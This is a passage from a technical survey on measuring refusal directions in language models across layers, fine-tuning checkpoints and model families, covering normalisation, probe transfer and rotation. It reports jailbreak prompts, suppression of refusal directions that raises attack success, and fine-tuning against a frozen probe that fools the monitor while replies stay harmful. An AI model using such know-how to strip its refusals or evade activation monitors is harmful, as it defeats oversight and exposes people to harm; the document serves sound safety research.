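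*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) trained models of equal width but different depth and found that the variance of the last layer's activations rose with the number of layers. According to *LayerRoPE* (2026), some newer designs limit this growth by shrinking each block's input or output, or by splitting the residual stream into several parallel ones. Researchers should therefore measure activation lengths in the model they are studying instead of assuming a standard growth rate.

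### A projection that rose almost 700-fold

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* shows how much of a layer curve can come from the length of the activation vectors. It measured a preference for owls rather than refusal. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on only those numbers, and repeated this step for ten generations, each time using the previous copy's output. Some of the preference survived, even though the training data after the first step contained no words. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

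To measure the trait inside a model, they took its activation at the last prompt token and subtracted the original model's activation for the same prompt. They projected the difference onto a direction built from other teachers. The average projection rose from 0.23 at layer 1 to 156.2 at layer 27. Relative to the average length of the activations at each layer, the rise was much smaller, and it had stopped by the middle of the network:

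| Layer | Projection as a share of activation length | Replies that mention owls after steering |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.19 | 1 of 300 |
| 14 | 0.33 | 4 of 300 |
| 16 | 0.42 | 6 of 300 |
| 24 | 0.42 | 225 of 300 |

Between layers 16 and 24, the teachers' raw projections more than tripled, from about 49 to about 164, while the average share stayed at 0.42. The raw projections then fell from 156.2 at layer 27 to 108.4 at layer 28, but the average length also fell, from 410.8 to 285.2, so the share was 0.38 at both layers.

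The last column of the table comes from a steering experiment on the original model, which never mentioned owls in 300 unsteered replies. The researchers added the teachers' direction at one layer at a time, scaled to about 0.94 times the average length of that layer's activations. The trait took up the same share of the activation at layers 16 and 24, yet steering produced mentions of owls in 2% of replies at layer 16 and 75% at layer 24. In a later test of all 28 layers, the rate was at most 2% up to layer 20, then climbed to 98% at layer 26 and fell to 8% at layer 28.

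A share of activation length therefore doesn't measure how much a layer's component affects the reply. The projection also came from a single token at the end of the prompt, while steering applied to every token of the reply. Late layers also aren't always the best place to steer. The paper cites earlier work that steered other traits in the same model at layers 16 and 20.

The cancellation that Patrawala and colleagues found may partly explain why steering failed in the earlier layers. They suggest that steering may have to overcome this cancellation, which is strongest in the first two thirds of a model. Here that would be roughly the first 19 layers. Neither study tested this explanation for the owl direction.

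### What the next block receives

RMSNorm divides the activation by its root mean square (RMS) and multiplies each coordinate by its own gain before the next block receives it, so the block doesn't receive the raw projection. As *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) notes, the gains are fixed after training, so they are the same for every prompt.

Suppose that all the gains are 1 and that an activation has 4,096 entries, a length of 64 and a projection of 16 onto the refusal direction. Its RMS is 64/√4,096 = 1, so the block receives a refusal component of 16. Now suppose that a layer adds a component of length 111, perhaps representing the topic of the request, at right angles to both the existing activation and the refusal direction. The length rises to √(64² + 111²), or about 128, and the RMS rises to about 2. The projection is still 16, but the next block receives a refusal component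 of only about 8, because normalisation divides the activation by its RMS.

The projection can even rise while the component that the block receives falls:

| | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation length | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| RMS | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Projection | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Component the next block receives | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Cosine | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

With gains of 1, the received component is always 64 times the cosine (64 is the square root of the number of entries). Plotting the cosines would therefore show the decline correctly, while plotting the projections would wrongly show the signal more than doubling.

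In Phi-2, for example, Tuomi measured the mean activation that different texts share, and its length grew from 8.7 at layer 2 to 51.1 at layer 28. After normalisation, the mean of the MLP blocks' inputs stayed between 6.6 and 10.1 over the same layers. Dilution can also be severe. When Tuomi gave the model a single repeated token, the divisor used in normalisation became 8 to 15 times as large. In the MLP's input at layer 8, the component along the usual mean fell from 6.8 to 0.9. Ordinary text doesn't cause this, and neither did repeating a sequence of four different tokens.

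Gains that differ between coordinates complicate matters, because they change directions as well as lengths. Take r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and gains of 2 and 0.5. Multiplying r̂ by the gains gives (1.2, 0.4), which is about 35° away from r̂. Two activations with identical scores in the residual stream can then give the block very different inputs:

| | Activation P | Activation Q |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | (5, 0) | (−1.4, 4.8) |
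| Length | 5 | 5 |
| Projection onto r̂ | 3 | 3 |
| Cosine | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Input to the block | (2.83, 0) | (−0.79, 0.68) |
| Component of that input along r̂ | 1.70 | 0.07 |

At layers 6 to 18 of Phi-2, the mean activations before and after normalisation had a cosine of 0.81 to 0.83, an angle of about 35°. The gains are probably not the only cause of this change in direction, because Phi-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of each activation's entries and adds a learned constant.

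A researcher can measure what a particular block receives by recording the activations after that block's normalisation and computing the direction from them. Each layer of Llama 3 has two such points, one for the attention block and one for the MLP, each with its own gains. The measurement shows only what is available to the block, since the block's weights may make little use of the component along that direction.

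### The last layer may be on another scale

A curve can also accidentally mix readings from before and after normalisation. Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library can return the activations of every layer in one list, which begins with the embeddings, so the list for a 28-layer model has 29 entries. The library's documentation page *Model outputs* warns that some models normalise the last layer's activations before returning them. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found this in the library's code for Qwen2 and Llama, where only the last entry is normalised, by the final RMSNorm.

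Comparing a raw layer with a normalised one has already misled researchers. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) describes an earlier layer curve for a six-layer version of T5, an older Google model. The curve had suggested that text became harder to recover from the activations at layer 5, but the software had already normalised the last layer. When the study recorded the last layer before normalisation and then normalised it separately, normalisation alone improved recovery by 38 percentage points. The dip at layer 5 was therefore at least partly due to the difference in normalisation.

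The owl study may also have measured activations after the final normalisation at layer 28, the last layer. Its activations became shorter there, and the researchers had no explanation for the low steering rate. Shin measured a median length of 547.3 at this layer of the same model before the final normalisation, compared with the owl study's average of 285.2. The prompts differed, but normalisation would explain the gap. The researchers scaled the steering dose to the measured length, so the dose at layer 28 would have been only about half as large relative to the raw activation as they intended. That could account for some of the fall in the steering rate to 8%, but not for the earlier fall from 98% at layer 26 to 51% at layer 27.

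The simplest precaution is to leave the last entry out of the curve. A researcher who needs that entry can record the last block's output directly, before the final normalisation.

### Each layer has its own direction

Dividing by length doesn't ensure that scores are comparable across layers, because most researchers compute a new direction at every layer, and those directions may not represent the same thing. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, for instance, takes the cosine of each activation with a mean-difference direction from the same layer. In a 32-layer model, the resulting curve joins scores on 32 different directions.

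Chua and colleagues found that the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B peaks around layer 12 and drops through layers 20 to 28. Suppose the cosine is 0.6 at one layer and 0.1 at a later one, and at both layers a prompt's activation has a component of 10 along the harmfulness direction and nothing else related to refusal. Its projection onto the refusal direction is then 6 at the first layer and 1 at the second. A researcher would see refusal fade with depth, although only the angle between the two directions had changed.

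The pattern differs in other models. In Qwen2.5 7B, the cosine stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, with only a modest rise in the middle. It rose more sharply at layer 28, but this is the last layer, so the final normalisation could have caused the rise if Chua's group used the library's list. When the group computed the directions from the first 32 tokens of the reply, the cosine between harmfulness and refusal fell from 0.45 to 0.27 between layers 12 and 27 in Llama, but rose from 0.42 to 0.69 over the same layers in Qwen.

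Chua and colleagues also plotted the average cosine score of several kinds of prompt at every layer, to check that their findings about jailbreaks didn't depend on their choice of layer. In Llama, plainly harmful prompts and DAN prompts, which assign the model a persona, scored high on the harmfulness direction from layer 12 to layer 28. Prompts from PAIR, which rewords the request, scored below zero at nearly every layer. This agreement across layers is useful evidence because the sign of the score doesn't depend on the scale of a layer's activations.

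The early layers contribute little to that evidence. PAIR's scores were among the most negative at layers 0 to 4, and the group suggests that the rewording makes requests look educational. But layer 0 is presumably the embedding, where an activation depends only on the token itself, so a harmfulness score taken there at the last token of the instruction can reflect only how the prompts end, for example with a question mark instead of a full stop.

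Using one layer's direction for the whole curve isn't a good alternative, because it makes a signal that changes direction look like one that weakens. The calculation itself is valid, since all layers share the same coordinates. In Phi-2, the direction of the mean MLP input had a cosine of about 0.99 between adjacent layers, but the small changes added up. The cosine was 0.81 between layers 6 and 22, and only 0.24 between layers 6 and 30. If a refusal direction changed as much, a class gap of 12 at layer 30 would measure only 2.9 along the direction from layer 6.

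It therefore helps to publish the cosine between every pair of layers' directions alongside the curve. Neighbouring points probably measure much the same thing when the cosine between their directions is high, but when it is low, a rise or fall in the curve may only reflect a change in what the direction represents.

### What a layer curve can show

A layer curve is most useful for showing the order in which signals appear. The separation d′ and the AUC on new prompts show this better than a projection does, because they don't depend on a layer's scale. If harmful prompts become separable from harmless ones at layer 8, but requests the model will refuse become separable from those it will answer only at layer 14, then information about harmfulness is available before information about refusal. The prompts need matched wording, because Wang and colleagues' classifiers did well even with first-layer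 activations, which suggests that differences in wording can be enough to separate prompts.

The layer where a curve peaks can depend heavily on which prompts are used, so it is less informative than it looks. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* chose the layer whose mean-difference direction best separated unsafe from safe prompts, and repeated the choice eight times, leaving out a different eighth of the prompt groups each time. Although any two runs shared most of their prompts, the chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 27 to 45 in Qwen2.5 14B. Many layers probably separate the prompts about equally well, so small changes in the data can determine which one is chosen.

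*Beyond Shallow Alignment* studies how training shapes refusal by dividing the length of the mean-difference direction at each layer by that layer's average activation length. It treats the resulting curve as a sign of when a model starts to encode refusal. In versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained on example replies or on preferences between replies, the curve peaked at layers 22 to 27 and then declined. In a version trained to reason about safety before deciding, it rose gradually without a sharp peak. The paper concludes that reasoning training spreads refusal over more layers.

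The difference between the curves is real, but a decline after the peak could mean either that harmful and harmless prompts move closer together or that the rest of the activation grows faster than the gap between them. Plotting d′ for the same layers would help distinguish these two explanations.

The curve also doesn't show which layers matter most for behaviour. When the same study copied activations between harmful and harmless prompts, the effect on refusal was largest in the late layers of all three models it tested. This test favours late layers, because copying a whole activation near the end of the network replaces almost everything that determines the next word. Patrawala and colleagues' results also suggest that some of what a layer adds may be gone one layer later, so a high score at a single layer can reflect a signal that the next layer removes.

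None of these curves can show that refusal is "twice as strong at layer 24 as at layer 12". Even d′ measures separation along a different direction at each layer, so a doubled d′ means the prompts are easier to tell apart, but doesn't necessarily mean the model is twice as close to refusing. A claim about two prompts is safer if it uses a layer chosen beforehand with other prompts and also holds at the layers on either side.

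## Comparing checkpoints of one model

Further training can shrink a model's refusal scores while making it refuse more often, or change its behaviour a lot while barely changing the scores. Checkpoints of one model are still easier to compare than separate models because they start from the same coordinates, so a direction from the original checkpoint can still represent the same concept in a later one. A researcher has to decide whether to reuse that direction or compute a new one.

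### Frozen and re-extracted directions

Researchers compute a frozen direction once, from the original checkpoint, and reuse it for every later one. It measures how far later activations extend along the axis that separated harmful from harmless prompts in the original checkpoint. To re-extract the direction, they run the same prompts through the later checkpoint and recompute the mean difference at the same layer and token. The re-extracted direction measures how the later checkpoint separates the prompts, even if the axis has changed. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) calls work with a frozen reference "anchored" and work with a re-extracted one "comparative", and uses both.

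A simple identity connects the two. Writing r₀ for the original mean difference and r₁ for the later one,

r̂₀·r₁ = ‖r₁‖ × cos(r₀, r₁)

The left side is the later checkpoint's class gap along the frozen direction. The right side is its class gap along the re-extracted direction, multiplied by the cosine between the two directions. So you can't tell from the cosine alone whether the original contrast has weakened. Suppose training adds a new difference between the classes without removing the old one, changing the mean difference from (12, 0) to (12, 8). The direction turns by 34°, and the cosine falls to 0.83. But the new mean difference has a length of 14.4, and 14.4 × 0.83 is 12, so the gap along the frozen direction is still 12.

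### Four reasons for a lower score

In the running example, harmless prompts average 4 and harmful prompts 16, with a standard deviation of 3 within each class. Suppose that after fine-tuning, the harmful prompts average only 10 on the frozen direction. At least four different changes could produce that number:

| | Harmless average | Gap, frozen | Gap, re-extracted | Cosine between directions | Activation length | d′, re-extracted |
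|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 75 | 4 |
| All activations shift by the same amount | −2 | 12 | 12 | 1 | about 75 | 4 |
| Harmful activations move towards harmless ones | 4 | 6 | 6 | 1 | about 75 | 2 |
| The direction rotates | 4 | 6 | 12 | 0.5 | about 75 | 4 |
| Everything shrinks | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1 | 47 | 4 |

A common shift also lowers the average score of harmless prompts by the same 6 units, so scoring them reveals it. Re-extracting the direction distinguishes a rotation from a loss of contrast, because a rotation changes only the direction of the mean difference, while a loss of contrast only shortens it. Shrinkage reduces the average activation length, but it may not affect the model's replies, since layer normalisation can cancel a change of scale. Real training can combine all four changes, so a paper should report all of these measurements.

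Harmful and harmless prompts become harder to tell apart only when the harmful activations move towards the harmless ones. Even then, the model may not refuse less, because training can also change how later layers respond to the same activation. Measuring the refusal rate therefore requires replies from each checkpoint.

### Nearly the same cosine, opposite behaviour

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, provide the clearest evidence that geometry and behaviour do not always change together. They fine-tuned the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three harmless tasks in sequence: completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. The simplest method trained the models only on these tasks. The other methods mixed in 500 safety examples: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful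 answers.

The researchers used these examples for replay, distillation, or both. Replay trained the model to produce the written replies. Distillation trained it to match the original model's scores for every possible next token, so it preserved the original behaviour, good or bad.

After each task, the researchers recomputed the refusal direction from the same 112 harmful and 112 harmless prompts, always at layer 16 for Mistral and layer 12 for Llama. They measured refusal rates on 60 other harmful prompts, and attack success rates on 240 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The table shows averages over three orders of the tasks, after the last task. Multiplying the cosine by the length gives the approximate gap along the frozen direction:

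| | Cosine with original | Length | Gap, frozen | Refusal rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral 7B**, original | 1.000 | 2.89 | 2.89 | 72% | 52.1% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 2.08 | 1.53 | 15% | 69.6% |
| Replay | 0.718 | 2.44 | 1.75 | 99% | 1.0% |
| Distillation | 0.976 | 2.92 | 2.85 | 70% | 46.7% |
| Replay and distillation | 0.960 | 2.85 | 2.74 | 94% | 7.1% |
| **Llama 3 8B**, original | 1.000 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 97% | 5.8% |
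| Tasks only | 0.891 | 2.43 | 2.17 | 64% | 38.3% |
| Replay | 0.827 | 2.51 | 2.08 | 100% | 1.2% |
| Distillation | 0.995 | 2.79 | 2.78 | 98% | 4.9% |
| Replay and distillation | 0.992 | 2.76 | 2.74 | 95% | 1.4% |

In Mistral, training on the tasks alone and training with replay turned the direction by almost the same angle, yet the task-only model refused 15% of harmful prompts and the replay model refused 99%. The mean difference was somewhat longer after replay, but length does not explain the difference in refusal either, because the original Mistral had a much larger gap along the frozen direction than the replay model and refused less often. In Llama, the replay model had the smallest gap along the frozen direction and the highest refusal rate.

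Behaviour could change even when the cosine was close to 1. Distillation and the combined method both barely changed the orientation or length of Mistral's direction, but the attack success rate was 46.7% after distillation and 7.1% after the combined method. The combined method also raised Mistral's refusal rate on a set of harmless but alarming requests from 13.0% to 60.5%.

The gap after replay may be small partly because the harmless prompts moved too. The harmless prompts used to compute the direction came from XSTest, which pairs safe questions that contain alarming words with similar unsafe ones. Replay raised Mistral's refusal rate on the safe questions from 4.8% to 28.0%, and Llama's from 4.8% to 24.9%. If a model starts to treat both classes more like requests to refuse, the difference between them can shrink while refusals increase. This can't be the whole explanation, because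 the combined method raised Mistral's rate on the same questions to 17.3% but hardly reduced the gap. Publishing the two class averages separately would help settle the question.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested whether each checkpoint's own direction still affected refusal. Suppressing the direction removed 69% of refusals in the original Llama, 65% after training on the tasks alone, and 71% after distillation, but only 6% after replay. This contrast held across three random seeds. The replay model's direction still separated the prompts used to compute it, although that is a weak test. The model's refusals evidently depended mostly on something else, perhaps a direction at another layer or several directions together. The researchers tested only one layer per model, so they do not choose between these explanations.

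They conclude that the training method with the lowest attack success rate cannot be identified by how well it preserves the original refusal direction. The data support this well for these models. The refusal rates come from only 60 prompts and an automated judge, but the difference between 15% and 99% is far too large to be explained by those limitations. In a smaller test on Gemma 2 9B, with one task order, suppressing the direction also had much less effect after replay than after distillation.

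A direction from one model can still affect its relatives. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) used a direction from the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B to strengthen refusal in eight publicly released relatives, most of them fine-tuned versions. Before this change, the eight models' safety scores averaged 4.9 points below the chat version's, ranging from 17.5 points below to 6.2 points above. The change raised their average by about 8.5 points.

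The choice of checkpoints also matters. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Llama on the tasks alone, its attack success rate after the science questions was 10.4% if they came first, but averaged 47.7% if they came last. In one Mistral sequence, the rate rose to 72.9% after the second task and fell to 57.9% after the third, a rise and fall that comparing only the first and last checkpoints would miss.

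### Rotation without a loss of accuracy

A frozen probe can keep working even after much heavier training. Marios Tsatsos tested this in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, using four base models, which had not yet been trained to chat. Each had two successors, the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its larger R1 model.

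For each base model, Tsatsos trained a logistic probe to separate XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts from its 250 safe ones. The matched wording makes this harder than usual. For example, a probe has to distinguish killing a Python process from killing a person. The probe used activations averaged over the last eight tokens, and Tsatsos always tested it on types of prompt that it had not seen in training. He then applied the same probe to the successors without any change, keeping even the base model's means and standard deviations for standardising the activations. Separately, he computed the mean-difference direction in each model and measured how far it had rotated:

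| Base model | AUC on base | Distilled: rotation | Distilled: change in AUC | Chat: rotation | Chat: change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

The directions rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUC barely changed, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC. On a second set of prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models wrongly refuse, the AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053. Small losses are still possible because the error ranges on XSTest extended to 0.045 below the base model's AUC.

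A short calculation shows why a rotation of 35° can do so little damage. Assume that the two classes form equally wide, round clouds of activations:

1. Along the successor's own direction, the class means lie d′ standard deviations apart.
2. Measured along a direction at an angle θ to it, the distance between the means shrinks by the factor cos θ.
3. A round cloud is equally wide in every direction, so the spread stays the same.
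4. The frozen direction therefore keeps a share cos θ of the separation.

For 35°, this share is 82%. A probe trained directly on the distilled Llama model had an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.1. Keeping 82% of that d′ would give an AUC of about 0.89, a loss of only 0.04. The base model's probe reached 0.897.

Across the four distilled models, the transferred probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, 6 to 16 percentage points more than predicted from the angle. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weight vector, so that part could not affect the score. The change from (12, 0) to (12, 8) in the earlier example is a rotation of this kind. The pattern is tentative because it rests on four models and did not appear in the chat models.

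Directions unrelated to safety rotated too. Tsatsos built 38 control directions in the same way from labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than the median. In the distilled models, these generally rotated about as much as the safety direction, and the direction for prompt length rotated more in every family. A cosine of 0.82 between two checkpoints may therefore reflect how much the training changed the model's activations in general. The sequential fine-tuning study had no control directions, so we can't tell from its cosines for Mistral and Llama whether the refusal direction changed more than other directions.

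The amount of rotation depends heavily on the kind of training. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also examined checkpoints trained only with reinforcement learning. For the same prompt, their activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. Because these activations rotate so little, applying a probe to such a checkpoint hardly tests whether the probe still works after rotation.

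A stable AUC also doesn't establish what the probe detects. A probe that responds to alarming wording would transfer well between checkpoints, because the wording of the prompts doesn't change. On XSTest, the probes clearly outperformed the best text-only classifier, which had an AUC of 0.728. On OR-Bench their advantage was smaller, and for Llama the probe's AUC was 0.669 while the classifier's was 0.640. Tsatsos did not measure refusals, so his result is compatible with large changes in behaviour like those in Mistral.

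### Why the ranking can survive when the threshold fails

AUC compares prompts within one checkpoint, so it stays the same if every score rises or falls by the same amount, but the error rates at a fixed threshold can change. In the running example, a threshold of 10 catches 97.7% of harmful prompts and flags 2.3% of harmless ones. If training lowers every score by 6, the same threshold catches only 50% of harmful prompts. If training raises every score by 6, the threshold flags 50% of harmless ones. The AUC is 0.998 in all three cases. Shrinking every activation to five eighths of its length also means the threshold catches only 50% of harmful prompts, because their average score falls to 10.

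Tsatsos's data contain a real example. At the default threshold of zero, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmful-sounding but benign OR-Bench prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. Yet the AUC for separating these prompts from toxic ones changed by no more than 0.042. The scores of toxic prompts presumably rose too, which kept the ranking almost the same.

In the same study, with the model held fixed, a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. Tsatsos attributes this to the lower scores of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, but overfitting may be part of the cause. At a threshold of zero, the probes caught 59% to 81% of the same toxic prompts, so the XSTest threshold must have been above zero. On new XSTest prompts, a probe with an AUC of 0.9 would catch only about 82% of unsafe prompts at a threshold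 midway between the classes, and would need a lower threshold to reach 90%. The XSTest threshold was therefore probably set on the probe's training prompts, where scores are usually too extreme.

A researcher who changes both the checkpoint and the test prompts can't tell which one changed the scores. It is safer to run the same prompts through every checkpoint and set a new threshold for each, for example at the 99th percentile of scores on several thousand harmless prompts. This doesn't require a new probe as long as the AUC hasn't fallen much.

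Thresholds are least reliable when training uses the score. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), fine-tuning against a frozen probe quickly moved the activations across the probe's boundary, but the models still gave harmful replies.

### The angle depends on the units

The size of a rotation also depends on how the researcher scales the coordinates. Tsatsos's angles come from activations divided by the base model's standard deviations, coordinate by coordinate, in both checkpoints. For the distilled models, he also computed the cosines without scaling. He repeated each measurement eight times, leaving out a different group of prompts each time:

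| Base model | Cosine, scaled | Cosine, unscaled | Range of unscaled cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 0.820 | 0.875 | 0.63 to 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.818 | 0.911 | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.855 | 0.912 | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.861 | 0.976 | 0.92 to 1.00 |

For Qwen2.5 32B, the same training appears to cause a rotation of about 31° with scaling and 13° without it. A few very large coordinates dominate the unscaled cosines and make them unstable. The eight runs also sometimes used different layers, which probably widened the ranges. Scaling each checkpoint by dividing by its own standard deviations gave cosines within 0.013 of those obtained with the base model's, at the chosen layers. But it puts the two directions in slightly different units, so it is cleaner to use the base model's standard deviations.

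Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not scale the coordinates, so their lower cosine (0.737, compared with Tsatsos's 0.820) does not show that their training caused more rotation. Sampling noise is a smaller problem when both checkpoints receive the same prompts. When Tsatsos corrected for it by repeatedly splitting the prompts in half, the cosines changed by no more than 0.03.

Comparing the weights of two probes gives a different result again. The cosine between the base model's probe and one trained on the distilled model was only 0.67 to 0.77 in raw coordinates. Tsatsos treats these values as lower bounds on the agreement between the underlying directions, because two penalised probes can differ even when those directions agree.

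### What drift during training can show

Several studies attribute the loss of refusal during fine-tuning to drift in a refusal direction. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained three chat models on reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue. They recomputed the direction at every layer during training and compared it with the original by cosine similarity, which ignores length. The direction drifted most during the first pass through the data, and drift was strong in the layers closest to the output.

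Du and colleagues then penalized changes in each training token's projection onto the frozen direction. In Llama 2 7B, ordinary fine-tuning had raised the attack success rate from 6.1% to 61.2%. The rate rose only to 28.8% with a moderate penalty throughout training, and to 20.5% with a strong penalty in the early stages. The penalty also reduced the drift, and they infer that drift is a key cause of the loss of safety.

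The experiment shows that the penalty helps, but the reason is less certain. Holding projections in place at every layer restricts training in many ways, so it changes more than the measured drift. A useful control would be to penalise projections onto a random direction to the same extent. Replay turned the direction at least as far as ordinary fine-tuning did in both Mistral and Llama, yet it made both models refuse almost every harmful prompt, so drift does not always weaken refusal.

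Asif and Mohammadi Amiri replace the single direction with a small set of directions from the original model. They followed Llama 3.1 8B through 1,000 steps of fine-tuning:

| Step | Alignment | Projected length | Drift | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 7% |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 41% |

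Alignment is the cosine between a harmful prompt's activation and its projection onto the frozen set of directions. Projected length is the length of that projection relative to its starting value. Drift compares the frozen set with a re-extracted one. For a single direction, it would equal 1 minus the absolute cosine between the frozen and re-extracted directions.

Any two quantities that change steadily over a single run will appear coupled, so the tight coupling that Asif and Mohammadi Amiri describe between the geometry and the attack success rate may not be causal. Alignment and projected length are almost the same measurement here, because alignment equals the projected length divided by the length of the whole activation. Both fell by about a third, so the activations kept roughly their original length, which rules out general shrinkage. But the table covers only harmful prompts. If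 harmless prompts moved in the same way, the cause could be a shift common to all activations.

A drift of 0.31 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.69 between the old and new sets of directions. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured a similar value, 0.718, for Mistral after replay, when its attack success rate was 1.0%. The two measures are not identical, but the comparison suggests that one can infer little about a model's behaviour from a drift value without knowing what the model was trained to do.

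A frozen direction can even show almost no signal in a model that refuses reliably. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) trained Llama 3 8B to keep refusing when earlier refusal directions were unavailable, and found ten directions in the process. Harmful prompts had average cosines of 0.07 to 0.08 with the first five directions and about zero with the other five, so a researcher who tracked one of the last five would have seen no sign of refusal. Yet suppressing all ten raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%.

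## Comparing different models

Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both have 32 layers and activations with 4,096 entries, so a probe trained on one will run on the other without an error message. But when Bakker and Louizos (2026) tried this in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, the probes performed at chance, because separately trained models don't share coordinates. A model does share coordinates with later models trained from it, which is why the frozen probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* kept working.

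### What two families do not share

Most pairs of models differ in width too. Activations in Qwen2.5 3B have 2,048 entries, so their dot product with a direction from Llama 3.1 8B is undefined. Depth ranges from 16 layers in Llama 3.2 1B to 80 in Qwen2.5 72B. Tokenisers split the same request differently, so its last token may be a full stop in one model and part of a word in another.

Chat templates also vary between models. The fifth token from the end is the end-of-turn marker in Llama 3 but something else in a model with a longer template. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) point out in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* that the last token of the instruction and the last token before the reply are the only reading points after a request that exist in every template.

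They tested what the scores at these two points measure in 15 models. For each pair of models, A and B, they took only the prompts that one model refused and the other answered. They calculated the AUC of A's score for predicting A's refusals and of B's score for predicting B's, then added the two AUCs and subtracted 1. If both scores ranked the prompts identically, the result would be 0, because among these prompts A refused exactly those that B answered. An AUC of 0.7 for A would then mean 0.3 for B. A score that follows each model's own decisions gives a positive result. For example, the probability that the reply opens with a typical refusal word gave 0.45 to 0.49.

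Scores at the last instruction token depended on the prompt in largely the same way in every model, while scores at the last template token followed each model's own refusals. Comparisons of refusal between model families should therefore use the last template token. A harmfulness score from the instruction token may reflect the prompts more than differences between the models.

### Unit-free scores and matched depth

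The simplest option is to build a direction in each model from the same prompts and compare d′ or AUC, neither of which depends on a model's coordinates or scale. This assumes that the two directions represent the same thing. It also measures how well each model separates the prompts, which may differ from how readily it refuses them.

The prompts must also be identical, including the harmless ones. *TERM* (2026) measured how well attention entropy, a different internal signal, separated harmful from harmless prompts in ten models. When the harmless prompts were school maths problems, the AUC was often high across many layers. With ordinary harmless instructions, it was lower in many of those layers. An AUC for Llama from one paper and one for Gemma from another may therefore differ only because the papers used different harmless prompts.

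Researchers also have to choose a layer in each model, and they often match relative depth, for example by taking the layer halfway through each network. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) provides evidence for this practice. Wolfram and Schein ran 2,048 web texts through 24 open models and, for each text, listed the ten others with the closest activations at every layer. For one text, the lists from layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven texts, while those from layers 10 and 30 of the same Llama model shared none. Across the models, the lists tended to overlap most between layers at similar relative depths.

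The match is only approximate. In that example, layer 10 is 31% of the way through Llama, while layer 20 is 48% of the way through Gemma. Similar neighbours among web texts also don't guarantee that refusal directions work at the same depth. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, added each model's own refusal direction at three depths and several strengths. The table shows the highest share of harmless prompts that each model then refused:

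| Relative depth | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 56% | 0% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 6% | 98% | 100% |

At each of these depths, the direction works in only one of the Llama and Qwen models. It is safer to choose the best layer for each model separately, using prompts outside the comparison, and to report how much the result changes at other layers.

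### Learning a map between two models

A researcher can also run the same prompts through both models and learn to predict one model's activations from the other's. Writing x for an activation in the source model and y for the target model's activation on the same prompt, the usual method finds the matrix W and vector b that minimise

Σ ‖y − (Wx + b)‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term penalises large weights. Subtracting one class mean from the other cancels b, so a mean difference r in the source model becomes Wr in the target. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) pairs layers at similar relative depth because using such a map assumes that the two layers represent similar features.

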